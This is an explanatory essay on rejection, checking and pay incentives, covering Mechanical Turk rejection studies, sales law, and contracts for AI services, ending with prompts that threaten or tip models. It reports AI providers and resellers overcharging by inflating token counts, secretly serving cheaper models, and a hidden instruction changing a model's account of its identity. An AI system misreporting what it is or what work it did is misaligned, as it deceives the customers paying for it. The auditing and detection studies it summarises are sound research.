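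The worker's ranking is the reverse of the institution's, although the worker isn't biased or misinformed. A worker who is much better at finding errors would choose to check, succeed about 80% of the time, and leave both sides better off than without AI.

Workers' choices can also change abruptly. Passing on the AI's output unchecked lowers a poor checker's expected reward by 1.4, because the job is less likely to succeed. If doing the job by hand takes slightly less than 1.4 units of effort, the worker does it all by hand, and if it takes slightly more, the worker leaves it all to the AI and doesn't check the result.

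A better AI can therefore make results worse. Suppose the job takes 1 unit of effort and the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. The worker stops doing the job by hand and sends on the AI's output unchecked, so the job's success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

Huang and colleagues use one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays to illustrate how to apply the model. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with AI help, while the AI alone did so in 14. AI help cut the time per case by about a third. The clinician's two-case drop could easily be due to chance, but a hospital that measured only speed would have seen a clear improvement.

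The institution could give workers a larger share of the gain from success, or it could reward checking directly. For the poor checker in the table, a payment of just over 0.3 for each thorough check would be enough, and the institution's payoff would rise from 4.9 to about 5.8. To make that payment, however, the institution would again need monitoring, this time to see whether the worker is really checking.

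## What happened where buyers of human work could reject it?

Checking is much less work for a buyer who never has to justify a refusal. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs such as labelling pictures and answering surveys, has long given buyers that freedom. A buyer posts a task and a price, often well under a dollar. A worker does the task, and the buyer has up to 30 days to approve or reject it. According to *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2020), the buyer could refuse payment for any reason or none and still keep the work, and the worker couldn't appeal.

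A worker whose submission is rejected loses the fee and the time spent, and their approval rating falls. This rating is the share of the worker's submissions that buyers have approved, and many buyers admit only workers with high ratings. Suppose buyers have approved 495 of a worker's 500 tasks, for a rating of 99%, and one buyer then rejects a batch of 20 tasks worth 20 cents each, or $4 in total. The rating drops to about 95%, and the worker needs 1,980 approvals in a row to get back to 99%.

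However, the rating is a poor guide to quality. Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues (2016) note in *Boomerang* that ratings are often above 97% regardless of the work's quality, partly because many buyers never reject anything in order to avoid complaints.

### Does the threat improve the work?

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) measured the effect of possible rejection by removing it. They offered 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling mistakes. They guaranteed some workers payment for finding just one mistake, and put one in the first two lines. When no bonus was offered, workers with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average than workers without it. Nobody had threatened the workers without the guarantee with rejection, but they seem to have assumed that a buyer might not pay for poor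 work.

The guarantee may also have lowered quality by showing workers how little the buyer wanted. In a follow-up, Ho and colleagues offered some workers a bonus for finding five mistakes and others a bonus for finding a quarter of the mistakes that other workers found. The two targets would be the same if those other workers found 20 mistakes, but the workers told to find five found 1.9 fewer on average.

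Fear of rejection explains another result less well. An extra dollar, paid whatever the worker did, raised the average number of mistakes found by 1.3. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers with more money at stake took more care to avoid a rejection. But their averages show that the dollar raised the number about as much (by 1.5) when workers had the guarantee and so had little to fear. Perhaps some of them didn't believe the guarantee, or perhaps people work harder for a buyer who pays well.

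Paying the dollar only to workers who found 75% of the mistakes that others found cost an average of $0.97 per worker, compared with $1.50 when the dollar didn't depend on the result. Workers found 1.3 more mistakes under either arrangement.

Bonuses also helped when workers had to spot differences between pictures, but had little or no effect when they transcribed handwriting or heavily accented speech. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a task is *effort-responsive*, meaning that more effort produces better work. Workers who spent longer proofreading found more mistakes (0.42 per extra minute), while those who spent longer transcribing did no better. Workers without a bonus already transcribed 95% of the handwriting correctly. They transcribed only 75% of the speech correctly, but they probably couldn't make out the rest however hard they listened.

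In this case, taking care barely changes the work's chance of passing, so no fee is large enough to make it worthwhile. Ho and colleagues recommend that buyers first run a small pilot at a flat rate to see whether people who take longer do better. This is a rough test, since slow and fast workers may differ in other ways.

Hassairi (2016), in *Effort, Productivity, Wage Premia, and Reservation Wages*, varied the stated risk of rejection. Workers tagged pictures and marked which ones were unsuitable for a general audience. Some were shown an approval rate averaging 93%, and others a rate averaging 56%. In Hassairi's preferred analysis of about 42,000 submissions, the stated rate had no significant effect on how accurately workers judged the pictures. A simpler analysis found that workers were slightly more accurate at the lower rate, by about a tenth of a picture out of five.

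Hassairi actually accepted and paid for all the work, and thinks this probably explains the weak effect. The effect may also have been weak because workers could infer from a 56% approval rate that the buyer was strict, but not that care would help. If careful and careless work both become less likely to pass, the incentive to take care may not change.

### Refusals that workers didn't deserve

*Taking a HIT*, by McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, reports comments from 391 US workers on Mechanical Turk's terms. Of the 1,092 comments, 437 were about rejection. Workers generally accepted that buyers should be able to reject careless or dishonest work, but they resented rejections caused by the buyer's own mistakes. One buyer rejected a survey on the grounds that the worker had skipped the translation section, but the survey had no such section. Another admitted not knowing how the system worked,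 but let the rejection stand and kept the data. People tend to comment on what annoys them, so the number of complaints doesn't show how common such cases were.

Workers protected themselves from rejection by avoiding unfamiliar buyers and choosing short tasks with clear criteria. One worker used a character counter to write 50 characters more than a buyer's minimum. The theory predicts that false rejections will make workers less careful, but they also affect which jobs workers will take. An honest buyer with a long or unusual task has trouble finding workers, partly because other buyers have falsely rejected work.

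### What is a buyer's good name worth?

Amazon didn't show workers how often a buyer rejected work, so many of them used Turkopticon, a volunteer-run browser add-on for rating buyers. Benson and colleagues explain when such ratings can keep a buyer honest. Let *y* be the value of a piece of work to the buyer, *w* the pay, and *f* the share of workers who know the buyer's record. A buyer who cheats gets *y* once for nothing, and then loses those workers. Honesty is at least as profitable if

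*f*(*y* − *w*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *y*,

where δ is how much the buyer values the next period's profit relative to this one's. If the work is worth $1, the pay is 60 cents and δ is 0.95, it is enough for one worker in eight to know the buyer's record. For a less patient buyer, with δ at 0.8, half of them must know it.

To test the value of a buyer's reputation, Benson and colleagues set up 36 buyer accounts and gave 12 of them good reviews, 12 bad reviews and 12 none. The accounts took turns offering 20 cents to anyone who would list the alcoholic drinks on a grocery receipt. (On the third day, a worker noticed the similar accounts and posted a list of them on Reddit.) Accounts with good reviews received about twice as many submissions per hour as those with bad reviews, and the work was equally accurate. Using an earlier estimate of how workers respond to pay, Benson and colleagues calculated that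 a buyer with bad reviews would have to offer 59 cents to attract workers as quickly as a well-reviewed buyer offering 20 cents.

The researchers then checked whether the ratings were accurate. One research assistant chose tasks from real buyers, and another did them diligently without knowing the ratings.

| | Good ratings | No ratings | Bad ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions the buyers rejected | 3 of 223 | 7 of 164 | 15 of 211 |
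| Average wait for a decision | 1.7 days | 2.3 days | 3.7 days |
| Effective pay per hour | $2.83 | $1.96 | $1.99 |

Working only for well-rated buyers paid over 40% more per hour. Refusals to pay explained only about a fifth of the gap. The rest arose because other buyers' tasks took longer relative to their pay, which a worker can't easily tell in advance. The comparison leaves out the damage that a rejection does to the worker's approval rating, so it understates how much a worker loses by working for a bad buyer.

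Turkopticon also went down seven times, for about ten hours on average. During these outages, well-rated buyers who rarely posted work lost workers, while well-known buyers with good ratings gained them. Badly rated buyers saw little change, presumably because their workers weren't using the ratings. A public record therefore seems most useful to honest buyers who are new or small.

A buyer's record is less useful if the buyer can discard it. Workers told McInnis and colleagues that bad buyers opened new accounts. Amazon later made this harder by requiring a unique tax number.

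A rating system can also hurt buyers who are too lenient. Gaikwad and colleagues built a system that shows workers how often each buyer rejects people with ratings like theirs. A buyer can lose good workers by rejecting them, or attract careless ones by never rejecting anything. In field experiments, buyers who knew that workers could see these figures accepted and rejected work more accurately.

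### Charging for each rejection

In *Rejection Design for Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Hu and Zhao propose that the platform charge the buyer a fee for each rejection. In their model, a buyer who needs a certain number of usable submissions recruits a larger crowd, accepts the best fraction π of the submissions, and pays *w* for each one accepted. Workers whose submissions are rejected get nothing.

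This is an *all-pay auction*, in which everybody pays what they bid but only the highest bidders win. Workers bid with the quality of their work, and they lose their effort if the buyer rejects the work. A worker of ability *s* needs effort *q*/*s* to reach quality *q*, so more able workers produce better work. Abilities are spread evenly between zero and a maximum *s*ₘ.

Suppose a large crowd competes for a payment of 1, *s*ₘ is 1, and the buyer accepts 70% of the work. The least able worker whose work is accepted has ability 0.3 and is willing to put in effort worth the entire payment, which produces a quality of 0.3. More able workers can match that quality with less effort, and the most able needs effort worth only 0.3. The bottom 30% would need effort worth more than the payment to match it, so they do as little as possible, and the workers above them have no reason to exceed that quality.

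In general, the highest quality is *ws*ₘ(1 − π). If the buyer accepts only 40% of submissions, quality doubles to 0.6, but the buyer has to recruit 75% more people to get the same number of accepted submissions. If the buyer accepts everything, nobody makes any effort.

A buyer who can reject for free will therefore recruit an enormous crowd and refuse nearly all of it. The platform then bears the cost of finding those people and of making them angry. If it charges a fee *k* for each rejection, the buyer's best acceptance rate becomes

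π = 2√(*k*/*s*ₘ).

With *s*ₘ = 8 and a rejection fee of 0.5, the buyer accepts half the work and pays 1 for each accepted piece. At a fee of 2 or more, it stops rejecting. The platform does best when the fee equals what a rejected worker costs it in recruitment and lost goodwill. The buyer then accepts the same share of work as it would if it and the platform were one company.

Many platforms instead set a minimum acceptance rate and refund the buyer for rejected work. Every buyer then rejects as much as the rule allows, whatever the task. Hu and Zhao prove that the fee earns the platform more than a single minimum rate for all buyers, but only as much as minimum rates tailored to each buyer. The fee's advantage over tailored rates is that the platform needs to know only its own costs to set it, while the right minimum rate also depends on the workers' ability.

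Hu and Zhao's claim that rejection benefits the platform, the buyer and the workers is a generous reading of their results. The buyer's net gain is zero with or without rejection, because the platform has no competitors and charges enough to take the whole gain. Workers gain on average, but only compared with a case where buyers accept everything, workers make no effort and the pay is zero. Someone who already earns money for honest work might well lose. They also assume that workers don't mind risk, that the buyer ranks their work correctly, and that a rejection doesn't harm a worker's later prospects.

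Hu and Zhao also acknowledge that a buyer might reject work and use it anyway. In the example with a fee of 0.5, if the buyer values submissions only for their quality, the platform also charges 0.5 for each accepted piece, so accepting costs the buyer 1.5 and rejecting costs 0.5. A buyer who can use rejected work therefore saves the worker's entire pay. To deter this, the rejection fee would have to be at least as high as the full cost of accepting.

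### What the law allows

Sales law generally doesn't let a buyer reject goods and keep them without paying. New York's rule that a buyer may refuse goods for any departure from the contract comes from section 2-601 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model for US states' sales laws. But the buyer must refuse within a reasonable time and notify the seller. A buyer that goes on treating the goods as its own has generally accepted them and owes the price. If the buyer doesn't mention a defect that it could have found and the seller could have repaired, it may lose the right to rely on that defect later.

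Under Section 2-508, a seller whose delivery is rejected can notify the buyer that it will fix the problem and then deliver goods that meet the contract, as long as the delivery date hasn't passed. It may get extra time if it had good reason to think the buyer would accept the first delivery. This right makes it harder for buyers to use a minor defect to get out of a deal they have come to regret. In *T.W. Oil v. Consolidated Edison* (1982), a New York utility refused a cargo of oil because it contained 0.92% sulphur instead of the promised 0.5%. The price of oil had fallen in the meantime, and the utility also turned down a replacement cargo that met the contract. New York's highest court ruled for the seller.

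Some contracts require payment only if the buyer is satisfied. US courts usually ask whether the buyer's dissatisfaction is honest when the work is a matter of taste, like a portrait, but they tend to ask whether a reasonable person would be satisfied when they can judge quality by ordinary commercial standards. In *Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction* (1983), General Motors' representative rejected a factory's aluminium walls because the finish looked uneven in bright sunlight from a sharp angle. The contract gave General Motors the final say, even on "artistic effect". A federal appeals court applied the reasonable-person standard anyway because the building was an ordinary factory, and the builder of the walls won its claim for payment.

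These sections of the Code cover goods, while most online piecework is a service. For services, a worker who has done substantially what the contract required can generally recover the price in court, minus an allowance for defects, unless the contract clearly says otherwise. The duty of good faith applies to services too, so a worker could in principle challenge a dishonest refusal even under terms as one-sided as Mechanical Turk's, though nobody goes to court over a 20-cent payment.

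### Keeping refusals honest without a court

Escrow assures the worker that the money exists and that the buyer can't disappear with it. But if the buyer alone decides when to release the money, escrow doesn't protect the worker from an unfair refusal.

An outside arbiter can overrule the buyer, but arbitration costs money. A $50 hearing makes sense for the $10,000 tax module but not for one small task. McInnis and colleagues suggest letting workers raise a shared problem with the buyer together, which would also make arbitration more practical. If a faulty survey causes 1,000 rejections at 20 cents each, $200 is at stake and one hearing could settle them all. However, the arbiter is another checker and can also misjudge the quality of the work.

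If buyers must return work they reject, they can't profit from refusing good work. This rule is easy to enforce for a crate of parts, but a buyer can copy a file before returning it. The tax contractor could prevent this by running the module on its own server until the firm accepts it.

McInnis and colleagues also propose catching some errors during the task. A survey could stop as soon as a worker fails an attention check, so that the worker wastes less time and the buyer gets no free answers. A quick response had helped the researchers themselves when a bug broke one of their tasks. Within minutes, 36 workers emailed them, and the researchers' Turkopticon ratings plummeted. They withdrew the task and answered everyone, and their ratings ended the day higher than before.

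Workers also asked for a chance to correct honest mistakes. A second chance protects careful workers from bad luck, but it can badly weaken the incentive to get the work right the first time. In the earlier case, care costs 10, careful work passes 90% of the time, careless work passes 40% of the time, and the fee is 20. With one attempt, careful and careless work both earn the worker 8 on average. If the worker can redo a rejected piece at the full cost of 10, starting carelessly earns 12.8 on average and starting carefully earns only 8.8. The fee would have to rise from 20 to 100 for a careful start to earn as much as a careless one.

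The buyer can't tell which mistakes are honest, so it can't reserve second chances for those. But it can charge for a second attempt. In this example, a charge of 8 restores the original incentive, if the worker can afford it. The charge for repeat inspections in US government contracts has a similar effect.

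## Can paying for results discipline the companies that sell AI agents?

A company that sells an AI agent usually gets paid even when the customer throws the work away, because it charges by the token or by subscription. Suppose the firm with the online shop wants an AI agent to answer its customers' questions. The provider chooses which model to run and how much computing to use for each answer. It also pays for the computing and receives the firm's money, so it is tempted to skimp, like the contractor who could rush the tax module.

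*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract works as an incentive only if the agent can act on it. A provider can act on it because it controls the AI system's settings, whether or not the system cares about being paid. But in the standard theory the principal writes the contract, whereas here the provider sets the prices.

### What payment by the token rewards

A provider that charges a fixed price per token earns more from longer answers. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) note in *Teaming Up with AI* that this can reward wordiness, while a subscription can reward lower quality because the provider keeps whatever it saves on computing. As preliminary evidence, they cite a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes, which let the model decide how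 long to think and set its default effort level to medium. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret this as a gain in profit at users' expense. The changes also made answers faster, so they don't prove that profit was the motive.

A provider can charge more for the same text. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that produces the word "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and double the bill, while the customer would see the same word.

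Customers could ask how likely the model was to produce each reported token, since many of the longer splits would look implausible. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible split is computationally hard, but a provider can overcharge without finding it. In their tests with a small Llama model, a dishonest provider using a simple search for plausible splits could overcharge users by up to 11.2% when the model could choose from a wide range of tokens, and by 0.28% when the model had a narrower choice. The researchers don't accuse any company of doing this.

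Charging by the character removes the incentive to misreport how text is split into tokens, because the bill no longer depends on the split. Providers still have an incentive to write long answers. Another option is to have an outside auditor send the provider a series of requests. In experiments reported in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025), such an auditor caught false reporting within about 70 outputs, with less than a 5% chance of accusing an honest provider.

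### Can buyers tell which model they got?

A provider can also charge for an expensive model and run a cheaper one, such as a smaller model or a copy of the advertised model compressed by storing its numbers less precisely. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several ways to detect this from the answers alone.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognize the model's writing | About 50% accurate at telling compressed copies from originals, no better than guessing |
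| Ask the model what it is | Reveals at most the model's family, and a hidden instruction can change the answer |
| Compare many answers statistically with the real model's | Little better than chance when only 20% of answers came from the substitute |
| Run standard benchmarks | Compressed copies scored almost the same as the originals |

On one broad test of knowledge, a large Llama model scored 78.2% and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. Such similar scores make it hard for an auditor to detect the substitution from test results, but they also suggest that a buyer who cares only about good answers loses little from it. Paying for results would penalize the provider only to the extent that the answers got worse.

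Cai and colleagues got a stronger signal from the probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens, but many providers don't reveal those probabilities. Secure hardware can certify which model is running, and in their test it reduced total output under heavy load by less than 3%. But the provider has to agree to install it, and the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Detection has since become much cheaper when the seller is a reseller that passes customers' requests on to other companies' models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that prompts a model to make simple choices, such as picking a number at random. Models pick some answers more often than others, and the most frequent answers differ between models. The test repeats five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with those from the official service.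 For the four models in the paper's cost analysis, these 250 requests cost less than five cents and led to the right verdict over 99.5% of the time when the reseller either ran the advertised model or replaced it completely.

An honest reseller can fail the test if it changes the model's settings, and a dishonest one can pass by recognizing the test questions and sending only those to the real model. The test also needs an official service to compare against, so it can't help a customer who suspects the official service itself.

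Some resellers seem to cheat. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial services used in 187 academic papers, and examined three of them closely. Of 24 endpoints, each a single model offered by a single service, 11 failed an identity test. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through the unofficial ones. The identity tests are probabilistic, so they don't prove which model was running, but a buyer who checked answers would have noticed the drop in accuracy.

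### Paying for right answers

A buyer can pay for quality and let the provider choose the model, rather than investigate which model the provider ran. Eden Saig, Ohad Einav and Inbal Talgam-Cohen began this line of work in 2024 with *statistical contracts* for generated text. The buyer scores the output and pays according to a schedule that makes the better model the provider's most profitable choice. The best schedules correspond to statistical tests, like the pass marks for human contractors. Sreenivas and Larson (2026) note in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* that these contracts can also work when the buyer doesn't know the provider's exact costs.

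Figures in Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, show how expensive this can be. On a benchmark of 50 software bugs, Claude Opus 4.1 fixed 61% at a cost of $27.03 per bug, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 50% at $8.05. Suppose these are the provider's costs and the buyer pays only for bugs that the provider fixes. By the earlier formula for the fee, Opus is the more profitable choice only if the buyer pays at least

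(27.03 − 8.05)/(0.61 − 0.50) ≈ $173 per fix.

The buyer then pays $105 per bug on average, almost four times what it costs to run Opus. With Sonnet, a fee of about $16 per fix is enough. When a fix is worth between $173 and about $880, the two sides together gain from using Opus, but the buyer does better with Sonnet.

The fee is so high because the result on a single bug is weak evidence of which model the provider ran. Ten fixes in a row are better evidence, since Opus is about seven times as likely as Sonnet to produce them. If the buyer pays only when the provider fixes all ten bugs, the rent disappears and the expected payment needs to cover only the $270 it costs to run Opus. But Opus fixes all ten just 0.7% of the time, so the payment for success would have to be about $38,000, and few providers would accept those odds.

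### How large a share should the provider get?

A provider also decides how long a model works on each question. Sreenivas and Larson assume that quality rises quickly with the first tokens and then levels off:

*q* = *M*(1 − e^(−*kx*)).

Here *q* is the percentage of answers that are right, *x* is the number of tokens per answer, *M* is the highest percentage the model can approach with unlimited tokens, and *k* is how fast it approaches *M*. The provider pays *c* per token, measured in units of what one percentage point of accuracy is worth to the buyer, and receives a share α of the result's value. If α is 0.2, the buyer in effect has a right to reject wrong answers and pays a fee of a fifth of the answer's value for each right one.

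The best share follows in three steps.

1. One more token raises the provider's pay by α*Mk*e^(−*kx*) and costs *c*. The provider stops when the two are equal, at *x* = ln(α/τ)/*k*, where τ = *c*/(*Mk*). If the share is τ or less, even the first token isn't worth its cost, so the provider does nothing.
2. At that stopping point, quality is *M*(1 − τ/α).
3. The buyer keeps (1 − α) × *M*(1 − τ/α). This is largest when α = √τ.

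The table shows a case in which τ is 0.04. All the amounts are percentages of the ceiling *M*.

| Provider's share α | Quality | Buyer keeps | Provider's profit after computing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 54 | 2 |
| **0.2** | **80** | **64** | **10** |
| 0.4 | 90 | 54 | 27 |
| 1 | 96 | 0 | 83 |

The buyer does best with a share of 0.2, although a larger share would produce better answers. At 0.2, the two sides get a combined 74 out of a possible 83. The buyer could capture the difference only by selling the job to the provider for an upfront price, which limited liability rules out.

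If checking costs the same for every job, the best share doesn't change. The buyer keeps less, and shouldn't hire the provider if checking costs more than the 64 the buyer would otherwise keep.

A provider choosing between two models earns more from the cheaper one when its share is small, and may switch to the better one once its share is large enough. Sreenivas and Larson estimated the share at which this switch happens for six small open models, using 2,962 maths problems and about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. They recorded how many answers each model got right within each token budget. The curve fitted these results closely once they allowed for the tokens a model uses before it gets anything right.

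In one pairing on the maths problems, the larger of two Llama models cost four times as much per token as the smaller one. The provider should switch to the larger model when paid a share of about 0.37. If only the larger model were available, the best share for the buyer would be 0.23, so the buyer pays more for it because the provider could substitute the smaller one. The larger model is still worth buying, because at 0.37 the buyer keeps the value of about 45 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 37 with the smaller model at a share of 0.14.

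Sreenivas and Larson then had a simple learning algorithm play the role of the provider. Over 2,000 rounds, it tried different models and token budgets and learned which were profitable at each share. It switched to the larger Llama model at a share of 0.41, and its switching points for other pairs were typically within 10–15% of the predictions. In two maths pairings where the theory predicted no switch, it always used the predicted model. Another algorithm, playing the buyer, settled on a share close to the best one.

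These experiments are better evidence for the mathematics than for how companies will behave. Sreenivas and Larson chose most of the token prices so that a switch would occur. The questions had known answers, so the check was nearly perfect. When large language models played the provider, they moved towards the better model as the share rose but bought too few tokens.

### When customers can leave at any time

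The ten-bug contract assumes that the customer stays for exactly ten bugs. Most customers of AI services can leave at any time, and Velasevic and colleagues show that this can cause contracts that work well over a fixed period to fail.

Suppose a customer pays for each success but leaves after the first one, such as a mathematician who wants a single theorem proved. The provider receives exactly one payment whichever model it runs. With the software figures, Opus would spend about $44 on average before its first success and Sonnet about $16, so Sonnet is more profitable whatever the fee. A contract that pays only for an unbroken run of successes doesn't work if the customer leaves after the first failure. The run is always broken by then, so the provider never gets paid and has no reason to run the better model.

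Velasevic and colleagues look for a contract that works whatever rule the customer uses for leaving, and that has the smallest possible maximum payment. The best one pays a fixed sum or nothing. When the customer leaves, it compares how likely the provider's record would be with the cheaper model and with the promised one:

*L* = (probability of the record with the cheaper model)/(probability of the record with the promised model).

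The provider gets paid if *L* is 1 or less. With the software figures, each fix multiplies *L* by 0.50/0.61, or 0.82, and each failure multiplies it by 0.50/0.39, or 1.28. The provider therefore needs about five fixes for every four failures when the customer leaves.

The fixed sum has to be large enough to deter cheating under the exit rule that makes cheating most attractive. For each rule, the sum must be at least the extra cost of the better model divided by a measure of how well the record distinguishes the two models. For a customer who always leaves after one bug, this is again $173. Longer contracts need a larger sum because the savings from cheating build up faster than the evidence does.

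An honest provider can still go unpaid through bad luck. If the customer leaves after one bug, this happens to a provider that ran Opus 39% of the time. The customer can reduce this risk by raising the limit on *L* from 1 to 20, which guarantees that an honest provider loses its payment at most 5% of the time, no matter when the customer leaves. The payment must then be larger, because cheating providers also get paid more often.

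Customers seldom know the success rates of models they can't see. Velasevic and colleagues therefore describe a version of the contract for which the customer needs to know only the quality level the provider promised. A running score rises after results below that level and falls after results above it. The provider gets paid if the score is low enough when the customer leaves. In their calculations with the same two models, this version required only a slightly larger sum than the ideal contract, provided the customer chose well how much each result moved the score.

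They also designed a contract to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 more profitable than one older Claude model, and it happened to deter the use of every other Claude model on the leaderboard. That isn't guaranteed, because a contract that deters the use of one cheap model may fail to deter the use of another, even one that is both less accurate and more expensive. Velasevic and colleagues also assume that the customer has enough bargaining power to impose the contract, which few shops have.

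### Ninety-nine cents per resolved case

A shop can already buy customer service by the result, on the seller's terms. In March 2026, the software company Intercom listed its customer-service agent, Fin, at $0.99 per outcome, on top of a charge for each staff member who uses Intercom's own software. Three events count as an outcome:

- The customer confirms that the answer solved the problem. According to Intercom's help pages, a reply such as "Ok thanks" is enough.
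- The customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help, which Fin's terms call an "assumed resolution".
- Fin completes a procedure that the shop has set up, even if the procedure ends by handing the case to a person.

Paying for results puts some of the risk on the provider. If a shop's customer asks a question, gets a useless answer and demands a human, the shop normally owes nothing, and Intercom pays for the computing.

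But none of the three events requires the shop's approval. The shop's customer does the checking, often just by closing the window. According to Stripe, the payments company that handles the billing, Intercom also defines and counts the resolved cases and sends Stripe the figures. US government contracts can also treat silence as acceptance, but in those contracts the buyer is the one who stays silent.

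Customers who give up in frustration look the same as satisfied ones, which weakens the provider's incentive to answer carefully. Suppose careful answers solve 55% of cases and cheap ones solve 35%, while another 5% of customers give up after a careful answer and 15% after a cheap one. Fin would record an outcome in 60% of cases with careful answers and 50% with cheap ones. At 99 cents per outcome, careful answers would bring in an extra 9.9 cents per conversation, so the provider would spend at most that much more on them. If only solved cases counted, they would bring in an extra 19.8 cents.

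A shop that suspects it's paying for lost customers can call some of them back, as the fundraising company did with its donors. It can also set a hard limit on Fin's usage or stop using it. Cancelling may be the stronger threat because it puts all of Intercom's future income from the shop at risk, though minimum commitments weaken that threat. Fin's terms mention 50 resolutions a month that expire if the customer doesn't use them.

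### Holding the fee in escrow

An escrow protocol takes the decision away from both the seller and the buyer. Crapis, Lim and colleagues published *ERC-8183* as a draft in February 2026. It proposes a standard for hiring agents through Ethereum, a blockchain that can hold money and release it automatically.

The client describes a job and deposits the fee, and the provider does the work and submits it. The provider is paid only if a third party, the *evaluator*, marks the job as completed. If the evaluator rejects it or the job expires, the client gets a refund. The client can reject the job itself only before depositing the fee, so it can't refuse good work later to save money.

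Under this arrangement, a provider whose work is rejected loses the fee after it has already paid for the computing. This gives the provider an incentive based on outcomes, but that incentive depends on the evaluator. CryptoSlate, a trade publication, notes that the standard doesn't by itself ensure that evaluators can be trusted or settle disputes.

One participant in the public *ERC-8183* discussion suggests making evaluators put up a deposit that they forfeit for bad verdicts, and assigning them partly at random so that clients can't choose a friendly one. The evaluator's expected loss would have to exceed the gain from corruption. Suppose a provider offers an evaluator $4,000 to approve a bad $10,000 tax module, and the deal has a one in four chance of being exposed. The deposit would then have to be more than $16,000, though evaluations of small jobs would be much easier to safeguard.

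Another participant asked why clients can't release the money themselves, which would be quicker when nobody disagrees. The protocol also assumes a single delivery and a single verdict. That suits a translation or a software module but not, as one contributor to the *ERC-8183* thread points out, an investment strategy in which the provider opens a position and has to close it later. Another post notes that evaluators' verdicts have no common format, so a provider's records with different evaluators may be hard to compare. The standard has had little use so far. One participant welcomed a newcomer's project as the first deployment outside testing that they knew of.

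### Why sellers may prefer to charge for tokens

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue that outcome-based pay could spread because customers like it. They report that Amazon's 2026 guidance on AI agents encourages it and gives the example of recruitment, where a company would pay one fee for each suitable candidate the agent screens and another for each person hired.

Recruitment also shows why the two sides might disagree over credit. The agent's provider may lose its fee because a good candidate turns the job down over a low salary, which isn't the provider's fault. It may also get paid for a weak agent's work because the employer is famous and people want to work there. Paying for screened candidates avoids most of this, but it rewards the agent for producing a long list. With Fin, a handoff to a person can count as an outcome even though the person does the rest of the work.

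*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) simulates a software firm that pays the AI provider 20% of the value of each verified fix and pays the employee who supervises the agent another 10%. This share gives the employee a reason to help the agent succeed. But if the same employee also decides which fixes count as verified, accepting bad work earns both the employee and the provider more money.

Evaluation is often noisy, especially when another AI model does the grading. In the software example, the buyer paid $105 for $27 of computing even with a perfect check, because the two models' success rates were only 11 percentage points apart. Errors in the check would narrow that gap and raise the fee further. A provider may not mind these errors. Saig and colleagues studied adaptive contracts, which let a buyer run a cheap check before a thorough one, and in their calculations the provider's profit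 fell steadily as the thorough check included more tests. In other cases, they found that adaptive inspection made both sides better off.

Providers also have reason to fear unpredictable costs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that the number of tokens a coding agent uses varies widely and is hard to predict, even for simple problems. It concludes that charging for usage will probably remain the most practical option until predictions improve. Unpredictable costs explain the caution of small providers better than that of large ones, which can average out random variation over thousands of jobs. But averaging doesn't help if a flat fee per result mainly attracts customers with unusually hard problems.

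Whether paying for results can discipline providers depends largely on bargaining power. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that if providers compete mainly on performance, customers may keep paying for computing, since they can punish bad work by leaving. If a few providers dominate, only the largest customers will be able to insist on paying for results. A small shop would have to accept the provider's terms, which would probably let the provider define success.

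The provider and the buyer can also split the risk. Suppose Fin charged 30 cents per conversation and 50 cents per outcome. If careful answers produce an outcome 60% of the time, the provider earns about the same as it does at 99 cents per outcome, and its income is steadier. But in the earlier example, where care raises the chance of an outcome from 50% to 60%, the provider would gain only 5 cents per conversation from being careful, instead of 10.

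## Does an AI system itself respond to the prospect of rejection?

When Fin fails to resolve a case, Intercom forgoes its 99-cent fee, but the language model that wrote the answer loses nothing. A rejection could still affect a model in three ways. The firm with the online shop can state in its prompt, the instructions it gives the model, that it will refuse a faulty tax module. The AI company can train the model on rejections, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. And if one agent works for the firm for months, the software around the model can cut the agent's budget, withdraw permissions or erase its memory after a rejection.

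Evidence about one of these is of little use for judging the others. Promised bonuses could have no effect on a model even if rewards in training produced most of its habits. A model that training has made careful may not react to a new penalty in a prompt. An agent that loses permission to send emails will send none, even if the model is not sensitive to penalties.

### Tips and threats in the prompt

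Some users believe models do better when threatened, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said so. *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five models. Each model answered 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, 25 times each, with a plain prompt and with eight variations. Two variations offered a tip, of $1,000 or a trillion dollars. Others threatened to punch the model, report it to HR, kick a puppy, or shut the model down and replace it.

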